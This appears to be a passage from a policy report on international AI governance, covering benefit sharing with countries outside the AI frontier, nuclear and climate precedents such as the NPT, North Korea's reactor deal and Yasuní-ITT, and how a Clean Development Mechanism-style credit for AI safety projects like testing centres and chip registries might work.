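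The MIRI draft would let the Executive Council penalize a country by demanding more monitoring, taking away AI hardware or calling for sanctions. Members could respond to a serious threat from any country, including a non-member, with cyberattacks, chip seizures or military strikes, preferably after other measures had failed. A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, or make them permanently unusable.

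Ordinary members would have little say. The Council could amend the agreement by consensus among its own members, while other countries could only send recommendations. Scher and colleagues argue that the US and China together could attract nearly every other state, and that a small Council could react faster. They may be right if both powers are badly frightened of superintelligence. Their proposal is designed for that situation, though they accept that the political will does not exist yet. If fear of superintelligence were weaker, a medium-sized country would have good reason to ask for money, security guarantees or votes before signing.

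### Benefits that change the balance of power

Benefits such as a disease-surveillance system, a crop-advice service in a local language or better internet cables would make a country richer or healthier without making it a more serious competitor in AI. Other benefits, such as large numbers of chips, chip-making equipment, model weights or detailed knowledge of training methods, would bring the country closer to the frontier.

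Donors mostly prefer to keep the current balance of power, including their own strategic lead, and they worry that someone will misuse what they share. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and narrow applications because these carry fewer risks. This help can also benefit the donor's companies, since people with a good internet connection are potential customers.

There is also a safety argument for the donors' preference. Dennis and colleagues point to models of competition in which sharing technology makes a race more likely, because it gives the lagging country a better chance of winning. Suppose a country has a one-in-ten chance of winning a prize worth 100, and entering the race costs 5. Entering is worth 5 to it on average, so a promise of benefits worth 6 should keep it out, provided it loses them if it enters. If the benefits come as technology that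 doubles its chance of winning, however, entering is worth 15, and the payer would have to promise benefits worth more than 15 to keep it out.

Recipients have good reasons to want the technology anyway. A government that only rents AI from abroad may find it hard to regulate, and foreign developers have little reason to build for its languages or diseases. Access to foreign models may also be less useful than it sounds. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues estimated that moderate use of an advanced model cost about $18 a month, roughly 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly, but about a third of the world's population lacked reliable internet access.

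Another reason is that a country with its own engineers and data centres can refuse a bad offer, while one that depends on a foreign supplier may have to accept it. However, skilled people are hard to keep. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022, so a training programme may end up supplying staff to the donor country's companies.

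An excluded country can spend cash on clinics or on chips, which makes cash more useful to the recipient but less predictable for the payer. Rented computing is a possible compromise. The customer gets computing power without being able to accumulate the hardware, and the provider can check what kind of work its machines are doing and increase, reduce or end access. But a payer that can end access at any time has a great deal of influence over a country that relies on it.

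### Does benefit sharing deepen dependence?

Critics of benefit sharing fear that the leading states would use it to keep other countries dependent on them, a concern Dennis and colleagues take seriously. If a country reorganised its hospitals or tax offices around a foreign AI system, the supplier's government might then press it for support on an unrelated issue. The help might also come with a ban on developing competing models or a requirement to use one company's cloud. Even if the donor had no such plans at the start, a later government could break the donor's promises, leaving the recipient more exposed than if it had never accepted the help.

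Safety rules can have a similar effect. If shared chips report how their owner uses them, the payer can check for dangerous training, but the recipient loses some control over its own projects. This conflict may be impossible to remove entirely. If the payer can easily withdraw a benefit, it can punish bad conduct but also extort the recipient. If the payer cannot withdraw it, the recipient is protected but has less reason to keep its side of the bargain.

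Countries that expect to depend on others will want a say in the rules, and at present most have little. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations count of participation in seven recent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries took part in all seven, and 118 countries took part in none. The proposals differ widely on who would get a say. Trager and colleagues would give seats on their organisation's board to states with and without frontier AI, along with technical experts and civil society, while the MIRI draft starts with two countries in charge.

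*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025) is intended to combine access with safety. It brings together redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what "Global Majority" countries (most of the world outside the rich West) need in place before they can use the benefits. The framework makes restraint part of benefit sharing by including non-proliferation, whereas Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as wider access, to which a payer may add conditions.

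That makes the framework closer to a complete bargain, but technology transfer conflicts with non-proliferation. Somebody has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to transfer. If the leading states decide alone, they can label anything that threatens their lead as dangerous, and the recipients remain excluded. If recipients share the decision, donors may hold back the most valuable technology from the start.

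### Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Parties able to help should also consider the needs of developing areas. The article sets no funding amount, no deadline and no penalty for a supplier that does nothing.

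The treaty has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal. It is hard to say how much Article IV contributed to other countries' restraint. Many countries that gave up nuclear weapons had the protection of a nuclear ally, and most had reason to fear their neighbours having them too. Without those other motives, a promise this vague would probably have achieved little.

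Article IV also shows how hard it is to separate benefits that shift power from those that do not. The plants that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for weapons. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries then began coordinating their export controls, which made the most sensitive technology harder to get. In a 2009 agreement with the US, the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel in exchange for nuclear cooperation. Iran has insisted on its right to enrich, and the dispute has led to sanctions, sabotage and, in June 2025, Israeli and American air strikes.

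AI chips are more like enrichment plants than power stations, because the hardware that runs a hospital's model can also help train a new one. Limiting the speed of connections between chips may partly solve this problem. Scher and colleagues explain that, with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Chips with slow connections could therefore serve users without being much good for large training runs. A donor could offer these chips with less worry, although better training methods might make them useful for large training runs too.

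Dennis and colleagues add that the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states has become more contentious over time. The countries without weapons accepted a permanent restriction, but what they received in return depended on the suppliers' goodwill. A similar AI agreement could draw the same complaint.

### North Korea's reactors

North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the decision in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In the Agreed Framework, signed with the US on 21 October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its graphite-moderated reactors, which are well suited to making plutonium for weapons, and to dismantle them once it had replacements. The US promised to arrange light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts by a target date of 2003. Until the first of these was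 ready, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year.

An international consortium estimated the cost of the reactors at $4.6 billion. South Korea, which had given up its own weapons programme under American pressure in the 1970s, agreed to pay about 70%, and Japan about $1 billion. The project soon fell behind schedule, and oil deliveries were often late, partly because the US Congress was slow to fund them. Builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002, a few months before the original target year for completing them.

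In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium-enrichment programme, which North Korea later denied. The consortium stopped delivering oil after the November shipment. By the end of February 2003, North Korea had expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT and restarted its frozen reactor. The consortium ended the project in mid-2006 after spending roughly $1.5 billion, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon that October.

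The frozen reactor produced no new plutonium for eight years, so the money was not entirely wasted. But the agreement put off the hardest steps on both sides. North Korea could keep the old reactor intact until it had the new ones, and the consortium could withhold the key nuclear components until North Korea had satisfied the inspectors. This protected each side from being cheated at the last moment, but it also let either return quickly to its old position. Each could also point to the other's failures, because the reactors were late and the enrichment, if the American account is right, was a breach.

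North Korea also learned that it could gain from other countries' suspicions. In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that it was building an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri. North Korea asked for $300 million to let inspectors see the site. It did not get that sum, but it agreed to visits in 1999, around the time the US gave it more food aid. The inspectors found a largely empty network of tunnels. Paying for such access may still make sense if the payer cannot otherwise rule out something worse, but it gives other governments a reason to build suspicious sites so that they can charge for inspections.

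### Ecuador's oil

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil in the ground at the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT) fields beneath Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon. In return, Ecuador asked other countries to pay $3.6 billion over 13 years, about half the income it expected to lose. It estimated that the plan, known as Yasuní-ITT, would prevent 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. The price was therefore around $9 a tonne, not counting the benefit to the forest and to the indigenous groups who live there.

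The price was not obviously unreasonable, and Ecuador was offering to bear half the cost. In August 2010 it set up a trust fund with the United Nations Development Programme. Contributors of at least $50,000 would receive certificates entitling them to a refund if Ecuador later drilled. The certificates dealt with one of the payers' main fears, but each government could still leave the others to pay.

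Correa ended the scheme on 15 August 2013, saying the fund had received only $13.3 million, or 0.37% of the total sought, although donors had pledged more for related work. Oil was also more expensive than when he made the offer, so leaving it in the ground cost Ecuador more. The state oil company began producing from the area in 2016. In August 2023, about 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop the drilling. The vote was a firmer commitment to leave the remaining oil in the ground than foreign payments had produced, although closing the wells has been slow.

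Ecuador's offer contained a threat from the beginning, because Ecuador made clear that it would drill if the money did not arrive. Germany's development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to pay into the fund, partly because other oil producers might demand the same. Ecuador could reply that it had the legal right to extract its own oil and was only asking for help with the cost of not doing so. An excluded country could make the same argument about AI. Whether such a payment is compensation or extortion depends mainly on whether the country would have gone ahead without the prospect of payment, and outsiders may have no reliable way to find out.

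### Payments for restraint that a country can undo

Late payment is easier to guard against than reversal. A payer can put money into a trust before the country gives anything up, as Ecuador's backers could have done, and the trust can release it in yearly instalments after inspectors report. If either side withdraws, the other loses at most about a year's payment or a year's restraint. Reactors are a poor form of payment here because they are worth little until they are finished. Access to computing is much easier to deliver in instalments.

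However, a fixed annual payment might not stay large enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, which would bring it to about one twenty-seventh after three years. In the earlier example of the race, entering cost 5, and benefits worth 6 were enough to keep the country out. If the cost of entry fell to a twenty-seventh while the prize and the odds stayed the same, entering would be worth almost 10, and the payers would have to offer more. This is one argument for restricting research as well as training, as the MIRI draft does, though the country would then be giving up more.

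Reversal could also do more harm in AI than it did in Ecuador. A country that starts drilling releases carbon gradually and can stop again. If a country trains a dangerous model and the weights leak, a refund does not bring them back. Scher and colleagues therefore prefer to control the hardware. They would require a departing state to give up its chips. They also mention installing switches that would let the US and China disable each other's data centres, and placing important equipment in third countries that could seize it. These measures would protect the payers much better than a refund, but they would also deepen the dependence that recipients fear, so a country might reasonably ask for a higher payment before accepting them.

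Threats made in order to be paid are harder to deal with, because the payment is meant to persuade countries to give up projects. A fund that pays only countries with a frontier programme rewards countries for starting one. If 5 of 100 countries outside the frontier are seriously considering a project, offering 6 units to each country that gives one up would be expected to cost 30. If another 20 announce projects in order to qualify, the cost rises to 150, and some of those projects may continue after the payments stop.

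Few countries could now afford to carry out such a threat. It would become more credible if computing got cheaper or if the benefits a country had already received included many chips. A country could also threaten to host a foreign developer that wanted to avoid another country's rules, which would cost the host much less than building its own model.

One defence is to pay every country that accepts the same restrictions, using a published formula based on, for example, population and income. A government could then gain nothing by announcing a project. But at 6 each, paying all 100 countries would cost 600 instead of 30, and most of the money would go to countries that were never going to build frontier AI. Those countries might have a fair claim to the money as their share of AI's benefits, but a payer that only wanted to buy restraint would have little reason to agree.

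## How would a project-based credit for AI safety work?

A payer could pay for one project at a time, after an auditor had measured what the project achieved, instead of paying a whole country for restraint. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) did this for greenhouse gases, and a credit for AI safety would probably copy its main parts.

### Why Kyoto let rich countries buy reductions abroad

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) comes from Article 12 of the *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC, 1997). Industrialised countries agreed to cut their combined emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels from 2008 to 2012. Each had an "assigned amount", the total it could emit over those five years. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a target of 95% of that level could emit 475 million tonnes over the period.

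Developing countries accepted no emissions targets. Karp and Liu (2000) noted in *The Clean Development Mechanism and its Controversies* that industrialised countries were responsible for about two-thirds of emissions at the time and three-quarters of historical emissions. This made it hard to argue that poorer countries should bear the cost. But emissions in developing countries were growing quickly, and cutting them there was probably cheaper. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let a rich country, or a company based in one, pay for a project in a country without a target and add the certified reductions to its own allowance.

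Both sides gain when emissions cost less to cut in the host country than in the buyer's. If a factory in a developing country can cut a tonne of emissions for €6, and the buyer would spend €25 to do the same at home, a price of €10 leaves the factory €4 better off and the buyer €15 better off. The factory's country may also get jobs, new technology or cleaner air. The savings could be large. Kerr and Millard-Ball (2012), in *Cooperation to Reduce Developing Country Emissions*, cite a model in which allowing CDM credits into the European carbon market lowered the price of a permit from $12.62 to less than $3.

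Developing countries risked little by agreeing to the CDM, since it merely allowed certain contracts and obliged nobody to sign one. That made it politically easy, but it also created the CDM's main technical problem. In an ordinary permit market, a country that sells a permit has one fewer to use itself, but a country without a target has no permits to give up. As Karp and Liu explain, a third party therefore has to determine what the buyer is getting by estimating what the factory would have emitted if nobody had paid.

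### One project from start to finish

Take an imaginary factory that burns coal for heat and could burn rice husks instead. Its owner first notifies the authorities that it intends to seek CDM status, and has to show that the CDM was what UNFCCC calls "a decisive factor" in the decision to go ahead. The owner then goes through the seven steps in the UNFCCC's *CDM Project Cycle*:

1. **Design document.** The owner describes the project, calculates the baseline by an approved method and explains how it will monitor emissions.
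2. **National approval.** The government of the factory's country confirms in a letter that it has ratified the protocol, that participation is voluntary and that the project contributes to sustainable development.
3. **Validation.** An accredited private auditor checks the design.
4. **Registration.** The CDM's Executive Board accepts the project. If one of the governments involved or three Board members object, the Board reviews it first.
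5. **Monitoring.** The owner switches fuels and measures the factory's actual emissions.
6. **Verification.** An auditor checks the measurements and certifies the reduction in writing.
7. **Issuance.** The Board issues the credits, one for each tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases.

To validate a project, auditors usually visit the site, interview the people affected and settle any outstanding problems before they write their report, in addition to reading the design, according to the Offset Guide's *Understanding Carbon Credits*. The public can also comment, because the UNFCCC's *CDM Project Activity Cycle* requires publication of the design document when validation begins. MECS, a British research programme on clean cooking, puts the average time from design to registration at about a year, with another year for verification and issuance.

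The number of credits follows from a short formula:

**credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage**

Suppose the factory would have emitted 100,000 tonnes in a year by burning coal. With rice husks it emits 20,000, mostly from the coal it still needs on some days. A nearby brickworks that used to burn some of the same husks now burns coal, which adds 5,000 tonnes of emissions outside the project, known as leakage. The factory earns 100,000 − 20,000 − 5,000 = 75,000 credits, worth €750,000 at €10 each, before deducting the share that Kyoto sets aside for administration and for helping vulnerable countries adapt to climate change.

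The auditor can measure the 20,000 tonnes, for example from fuel receipts, but the 100,000 can only be estimated because that coal was never burned. The credit is only as reliable as this estimate and the test of whether the owner would have switched fuels anyway.

### What already exists for AI

As of late 2026, no published scheme appears to issue credits for AI safety projects the way the CDM did for emission reductions, though some proposals resemble parts of the CDM.

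Several proposals borrow from cap-and-trade, in which a regulator limits the total amount of something and companies trade permits to use it. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests permits for the compute used in high-stakes training runs. Independent evaluators would help set a multiplier for each developer, which would be lower for developers with better safeguards. A run using 100 units of compute would need 80 permits with a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 with a multiplier of 1.5. Governments could spend the money from permit auctions on auditing and evaluation in countries that lack them. A testing centre there might therefore receive a grant, but it would not earn credits that it could sell.

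*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and co-authors in which countries cap their production of compute and robots, auction tradable permits and share the revenue among citizens. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes allowances for the computing that companies use to run models, mainly to make AI more efficient. It contrasts this with baseline-and-credit programmes like the CDM, which do not limit the total, because every newcomer that does better than the baseline earns more credits. Credits for AI safety would have the same weakness, since many careful projects could earn them while the most dangerous developer changed nothing.

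Some proposals use "credit" to mean something other than a certificate that a country can count towards an obligation. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes recording "participation credits" when, for example, a test that a community group contributed catches a fault in an updated model. These credits would help an organisation decide whom to pay, but would not be a currency. The AI Frontiers article *Catalytic Regulation* suggests tax credits. Other proposals reward safety without credits. Ball (2025) would give certified developers protection from some lawsuits, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues for catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens.

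The closest thing to a working trial comes from philanthropy. In an "impact market", investors fund a charitable project early, and a donor may later buy certificates of what it achieved. The Hypercerts white paper, which proposes a standard format for these certificates, gives preventing existential risks from AI as an example of a goal. The donation platform GiveWiki specialised in AI safety but reopened to all causes after barely nine months, according to Drescher's *GiveWiki and the Markets of Impact*.

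Manifund, a charitable funding platform, tried the idea with a round of small grants for forecasting projects. Its account, *what happened to impact markets*, says that small trials were not worth the complication, because coordination took a lot of effort and few people could judge projects as startup investors do. Manifund still thinks impact markets would be the best way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale. Nobody had to buy the certificates, so demand depended on the generosity of a few donors, whereas the CDM had buyers because governments had accepted targets.

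### An illustration: the testing centre

The following scheme is invented, and nobody has proposed it in this form. An excluded country opens a centre that evaluates 12 AI models a year. Without the project, the country's existing laboratory would have evaluated 4, and the centre takes over that work. The project therefore adds 8 evaluations. Since an evaluation is something to increase, the CDM formula runs the other way round:

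**credits = project evaluations − baseline evaluations − leakage**

Leakage would occur if, say, the centre hired engineers from a neighbouring country's institute, which then had to cancel 2 evaluations. The centre would earn 6 credits instead of 8. The rest of the example assumes no leakage.

The 8 credits measure completed testing, which is not the same as reduced risk. An evaluation might be an afternoon of questions put to a model over the internet, or two months of work by specialists with access to its weights. If both earned one credit, the centre would do the quick one. The rules would have to specify which dangers to test for, how much access the testers need and what they must publish.

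Even a thorough evaluation improves safety only if someone acts on it. If 6 of the 8 evaluations find nothing new, one finds a flaw that the developer fixes and one finds a flaw that the developer ignores, all 8 still earn a credit. A stricter rule could award credits only for flaws that developers fix, but then the centre would earn nothing for confirming that a model was safe, and would have a reason to exaggerate small problems.

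An auditor could confirm that the centre had done 12 tests to the agreed standard, but would be guessing about how much harm they prevented. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on how they manage AI risks. Few disclosed their full methods or checked systematically whether their documented controls matched their practice. Evaluation reports also tend to omit details that a reader would need to interpret them.

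The member countries would need a body to issue the credits, like the Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), and auditors who do not work for the centre or its government. The existing network of government AI testing institutes has the expertise to define a standard evaluation. But it would be a poor choice to issue the credits, because its members would be among those earning them.

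Nobody is currently required to buy the credits. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but a developer cannot meet that duty by paying for a test of somebody else's model. To create demand, a treaty might require each host country to carry out 20 qualifying evaluations a year and let it count purchased credits towards the 20. Without this obligation, the centre would have no customers for its certificates, much like the sellers in the impact markets.

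If approval and issuance took two years, as in the CDM, the models that the centre tested would be out of date before it got its first payment. A delay that is only inconvenient for a factory with a bank loan could force a new public institute to close. The Board might also have to rewrite its definition of a standard evaluation while projects were still waiting for approval under the old one.

### Three ways to pay for the evaluations

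Suppose an evaluation costs the centre €200,000 and would cost the host country €500,000. At a price of €300,000 per credit, the centre earns €2.4 million from its 8 credits. The effect of this payment depends on what happens to the credits afterwards.

In the first design, the host country uses the credits as offsets. It does 12 evaluations itself and buys 8 credits to meet its duty of 20. It saves €1.6 million, and the centre makes a surplus of €800,000. In the second design, an international fund buys the 8 credits and cancels them so that no country can use them. The host must still do all 20 evaluations itself. In the third design, there are no credits. A payer signs a contract with the centre and pays when an auditor confirms the results, and the host's duty stays at 20.

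The table shows how many evaluations the host country and the other country do in total. In one case, the payment causes the 8 extra evaluations. In the other, the centre would have opened and done all 12 without the payment.

| Design | If payment causes the 8 | If they would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 20 + 4 = 24 | 20 + 12 = 32 |
| Offset | 12 + 12 = 24 | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| Fund buys and cancels credits | 20 + 12 = 32 | 20 + 12 = 32 |
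| Payment for verified results | 20 + 12 = 32 | 20 + 12 = 32 |

If the credits are valid, an offset moves 8 evaluations from one country to another, which saves money but leaves the total at 24. If the credits are worthless, the total falls by 8. A payer who buys worthless results through a fund or a contract wastes €2.4 million, but the number of evaluations does not fall.

Kyoto's rules work the same way. Under Article 3, a rich country adds every CDM credit it acquires to the amount it may emit. The factory's 75,000 credits permit 75,000 tonnes of emissions elsewhere. If the true reduction was only 50,000 tonnes, total emissions rise by 25,000 tonnes, even though everyone has followed the rules.

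The argument for offsets is that cheaper compliance can persuade governments to accept stricter targets. If the host agreed to a duty of 25 evaluations instead of 20 because it could buy credits, it would do 17 itself and the total would be 29, five more than with no scheme. Offsets can also bring in company money, since a host government could pass its duty on to developers. The argument is reasonable, but the stricter target has to be part of the deal from the start, because once a government has accepted a duty of 20, credits only help it do less at home.

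Another reason to be wary of offsets in AI is that testing a modest model in one place does not make up for leaving a powerful one untested in another. Carbon differs because a tonne of carbon dioxide does roughly the same damage wherever it is emitted. In AI, risk could therefore rise without showing up in the table's total of 24, even when every credit is genuine. Requiring the centre to test the host's own models would solve this problem, but the host would then be outsourcing its testing under an ordinary contract and would not need credits.

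Offsets also need rules against counting the same result twice. Under the Paris Agreement, a country that sells a tonne of reductions must add a tonne to its own emissions count. Jain and Deshmukh (2025), in *How to Fully Operationalize Article 6 of the Paris Agreement*, report that Zambia therefore plans to sell only reductions from expensive projects and keep the cheap ones for its own target. If the country with the testing centre later accepted a duty of its own, it could not count evaluations toward that duty if it had sold the credits for them, and might regret having sold the easy ones.

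A fund that buys and cancels credits avoids most of these problems. The Paris Agreement's central crediting scheme, the Article 6.4 mechanism, allows for something similar. Johnstone, Pelz and Kuci (2025), in *Towards a Net Zero Aligned Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism*, explain that buyers can claim its credits towards their own targets or as a contribution to climate mitigation, and a draft UNFCCC decision provides for voluntary cancellation. A testing centre could offer standard credits to several funds and sell to the highest bidder. But the fund would need a registry to stop anyone from using cancelled credits, and it would depend on contributions from countries that might prefer to let others pay.

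The third design is simpler. Kerr and Millard-Ball describe arrangements that fall between tradable credits and ordinary grants, including Norway's agreement to pay Brazil for results in protecting its forests. They note that a payer can combine features of credits and grants, for instance by rewarding effort as well as results. For the testing centre, a payer might give €1.2 million once inspectors had seen the staff and equipment, then €150,000 for each of the 8 extra evaluations. The total is still €2.4 million, but half of it arrives when the centre most needs it.

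A contract can also include terms that are hard to fit into a tradable unit. For example, the payer could ask for tests of a particular model, or pay more for difficult work. But each contract takes time to negotiate, and there is no market price to show whether another country could do the same work for less. The lack of a market price probably matters little, because there are only a handful of testing centres in the world.

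A government that pays under either of the last two designs might still cut its domestic safety budget by the same amount, but neither design entitles it to do so.

### Which projects have something to measure?

Of the projects a host country might offer, independent testing is the easiest to count, with the drawbacks already described. Security upgrades are harder to count, although they are easy to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on questions such as whether they had a programme to detect insider threats and whether they controlled access to model weights specifically. An auditor can answer yes or no to each. But a company with six controls is not twice as secure as one with three, because a thief needs only one way in. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines security as protection against unauthorised access, theft,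 manipulation and disruption, and the absence of a known theft is weak evidence of that protection. Paying for passing a demanding security audit would make more sense than giving credit for each control.

A host might also ask for credit for the compute its developers use for safety. Compute has a natural unit, but it measures the input to safety work rather than the result. OpenAI's monitoring overhead of roughly 20% would earn fewer credits if its engineers found a way to do the same monitoring with half the compute. Deciding what qualifies is also difficult. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) suggests that regulators adding up the compute behind a model exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material out of training data or training the model to refuse criminal requests. Regulators could require developers to justify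 each exemption in a form that outsiders could audit. The same test might determine eligibility for credits, although it would exclude much of the research that improves both safety and performance.

Setting the baseline is a bigger obstacle. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that developers do not yet keep the records that an audit would require. Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety relied on best-effort labels covering a single week. A developer that wanted credits could label less of its work as safety this year and more next year, and so appear to have improved without doing any more safety research.

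Excluded countries have different projects to offer.

| Project | What an auditor could check | How the measure could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | Staff who pass a practical test; evaluations completed to a standard | Trained staff may leave, and developers may ignore the findings |
| Incident reporting | Whether the system works, and how quickly officials investigate reports | More reports can mean more accidents or better reporting |
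| Chip registry | The number of registered chips that inspectors find where the owner said they were | Owners may hide the chips that matter most |

Incident reporting is probably the worst fit for a credit. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that developers should share safety-critical information with governments and others so they can spot new risks sooner and write better rules. The benefit is spread thinly over everyone who reads the reports. Crediting each report would give a government reason to collect trivial ones, while crediting a fall in reports would give it reason to collect none. A payer could instead send unannounced test reports to the agency that handles incident reports and pay according to how well its staff responded.

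A chip registry comes closest to the CDM's kind of measurement. Chips are physical objects, and Christoph notes that cloud companies already meter and bill for compute use. For example, a country might have an estimated 50,000 advanced chips, of which 10,000 would be registered without the project. The project raises the number registered to 45,000. Inspectors visit a random sample of 200 and find 180 (90%) in the right place, so the auditor accepts 40,500. If the 10,000 in the baseline are all accurate, the project has added 30,500 verified registrations.

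Chip registrations could be credits, since each covers a similar object and an auditor can check a sample cheaply. Leakage would be a problem because owners could move chips to a country without a register. The payer should also fix the number of eligible chips in advance, or a country could import more to register them. But registrations would make little sense as offsets. A host country that bought 30,500 registrations from abroad and left the same number of its own chips unregistered would lose track of hardware close to the frontier in exchange for information about hardware that may never train a dangerous model. A fund or a direct payer could buy the same registrations without allowing the host to leave its own chips unregistered.

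## How can one tell whether a safety measure would have happened anyway?

The testing centre in the earlier illustration earned 8 credits on the assumption that its country would otherwise have done only 4 evaluations. The centre should have earned nothing if the government had already decided to open it. Kerr and Millard-Ball point out that whether a project would have happened anyway is no easier to tell after it has finished than before it started.

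### The CDM's test, step by step

CDM applicants had to rely on indirect evidence. They usually followed UNFCCC's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012), a version UNFCCC still listed as active in early 2026. A project that is the first of its kind in its area passes at once. Other applicants list the legal alternatives, then show either that the project is a poor investment or that some barrier blocks it, and finally show that similar projects are not already common.

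Two invented applicants can show how these steps might work for AI. One is a laboratory seeking credit for a €40 million upgrade to make its model weights harder to steal, and the other is the government testing centre.

**Legal alternatives.** The applicant lists what it could realistically do instead, including the same project without credits, and removes anything illegal. If only the project is left, the law already requires it and it earns no credits. The evidence is laws and permits, but the applicant can leave out the most likely alternative. The laboratory might compare its upgrade with doing nothing, even though its engineers had proposed the same upgrade for the following year. An applicant may also keep an illegal alternative on the list if it shows that the authorities systematically fail to enforce the law. A government that passed a testing law and then ignored it could still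 claim credits for the centre's tests.

In an **investment analysis**, the applicant shows that the project brings in no income apart from credits, that it earns less than an alternative, or that its return falls below a benchmark. The evidence is a forecast of costs and income, so the applicant can overstate the costs, understate the income or choose a high benchmark. Governments can also make projects look unprofitable. Kerr and Millard-Ball describe suspicions that Chinese regulators, who set a different electricity price for each wind farm, chose low prices for this purpose. The researchers who studied these prices did not claim to know whether this had happened, and concluded that outsiders could not find out.

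The laboratory's forecast would depend on an even less certain number, the amount by which the upgrade lowers the chance of theft. Suppose a theft would cost the company €1 billion. If the upgrade lowers the chance by 3 percentage points over its lifetime, it saves an expected €30 million, which is €10 million less than it costs, so it passes the test. With a reduction of 5 points it would make €10 million and fail, and no auditor could reliably tell the two reductions apart.

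The centre's only income is credits, so it passes the test automatically. But governments pay for many things that make no money, so passing doesn't show whether this government would have paid for the centre anyway.

In **barrier analysis**, the applicant identifies an obstacle, such as a lack of trained staff or bank loans, that would stop the project but leave at least one alternative possible. Almost every project faces difficulties, so applicants are tempted to describe an ordinary one as insurmountable. Kerr and Millard-Ball cite a review in which 43% of the projects using barrier analysis did not explain why the barriers would have stopped them.

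The laboratory might say that security engineers are scarce, but a company that can spend €40 million on an upgrade can probably outbid most other employers for them. The centre has a better case if the country has no trained evaluators and no budget to hire any. But if the real obstacle is that developers refuse to let the centre test their models, credits will not remove it.

For the common practice test, the applicant counts comparable facilities in the country, leaving out other CDM projects. A technology is common practice if more than three of these facilities, and more than 20% of them, use it. Applicants can define their technology so narrowly that hardly anyone else uses it.

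This rule would be almost useless for frontier AI. If three of a country's five other laboratories already have the same protection, the share is 60%, but the upgrade still passes because it fails only if more than three have it. A national testing centre is often the first in its country, so it could skip the procedure.

UNFCCC's *Combined tool to identify the baseline scenario and demonstrate additionality*, a related CDM document, tells auditors to check the credibility of all the applicant's data and assumptions. But the applicant chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to overlook problems. Kerr and Millard-Ball note that the CDM's Executive Board penalised some auditors without removing that conflict of interest.

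### One baseline for everybody

A standardised baseline applies the same figure to every project of a given type, so applicants have less opportunity to adjust it. For example, the rules might assume that any country of a certain size would do 4 evaluations a year without payment. Officials can calculate this figure once from data on many countries, which makes each application cheaper.

If every country had the same baseline of 4 evaluations, a country that already does 7 would earn 3 credits for changing nothing, while a country that does 1 would have to add 3 before it earned anything. The first country is more likely to apply, so a baseline that is right on average can still give too many credits to the countries that join.

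### The Article 6.4 rules

The Article 6.4 mechanism has stricter rules than the CDM. The current version of UNFCCC's *Demonstration of additionality in mechanism methodologies*, in force since 21 May 2026, requires a project to go beyond its legal obligations, avoid locking in polluting technology, and be something that would not have happened without the mechanism's incentives. UNFCCC has drafted a third version that would cover programmes made up of many small projects.

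Investment analysis is now the default. Barrier analysis is mainly for households and for small organisations that cannot usually get outside finance, so the laboratory would struggle to cite a shortage of engineers as a barrier. An applicant that uses either method must also show that the project is not common practice. Applicants cannot use anecdotes as evidence of a barrier, or include the cost of applying for credits to make a project look less profitable. Carbon Mechanisms' *Key Outcomes of the 19th Meeting of the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body* (2025) reports that the Supervisory Body adopted a detailed tool for investment analysis in October 2025.

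The financial figures must also match what the applicant's managers, investors and lenders saw when the project began. If the laboratory's security team had told the board that the upgrade would lower the chance of theft by 5 points, the laboratory could not tell the auditor that the reduction was 3 points. This check would be useful at first, but security teams would soon learn to write board papers that support the application.

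Under another rule, if a project's public funding is larger than its expected income from credits, the applicant must show that the government would not have covered the shortfall. A testing centre with a grant of €3 million and expected credit income of €2.4 million would have to show this, probably with budget papers from the same government that wanted the credits.

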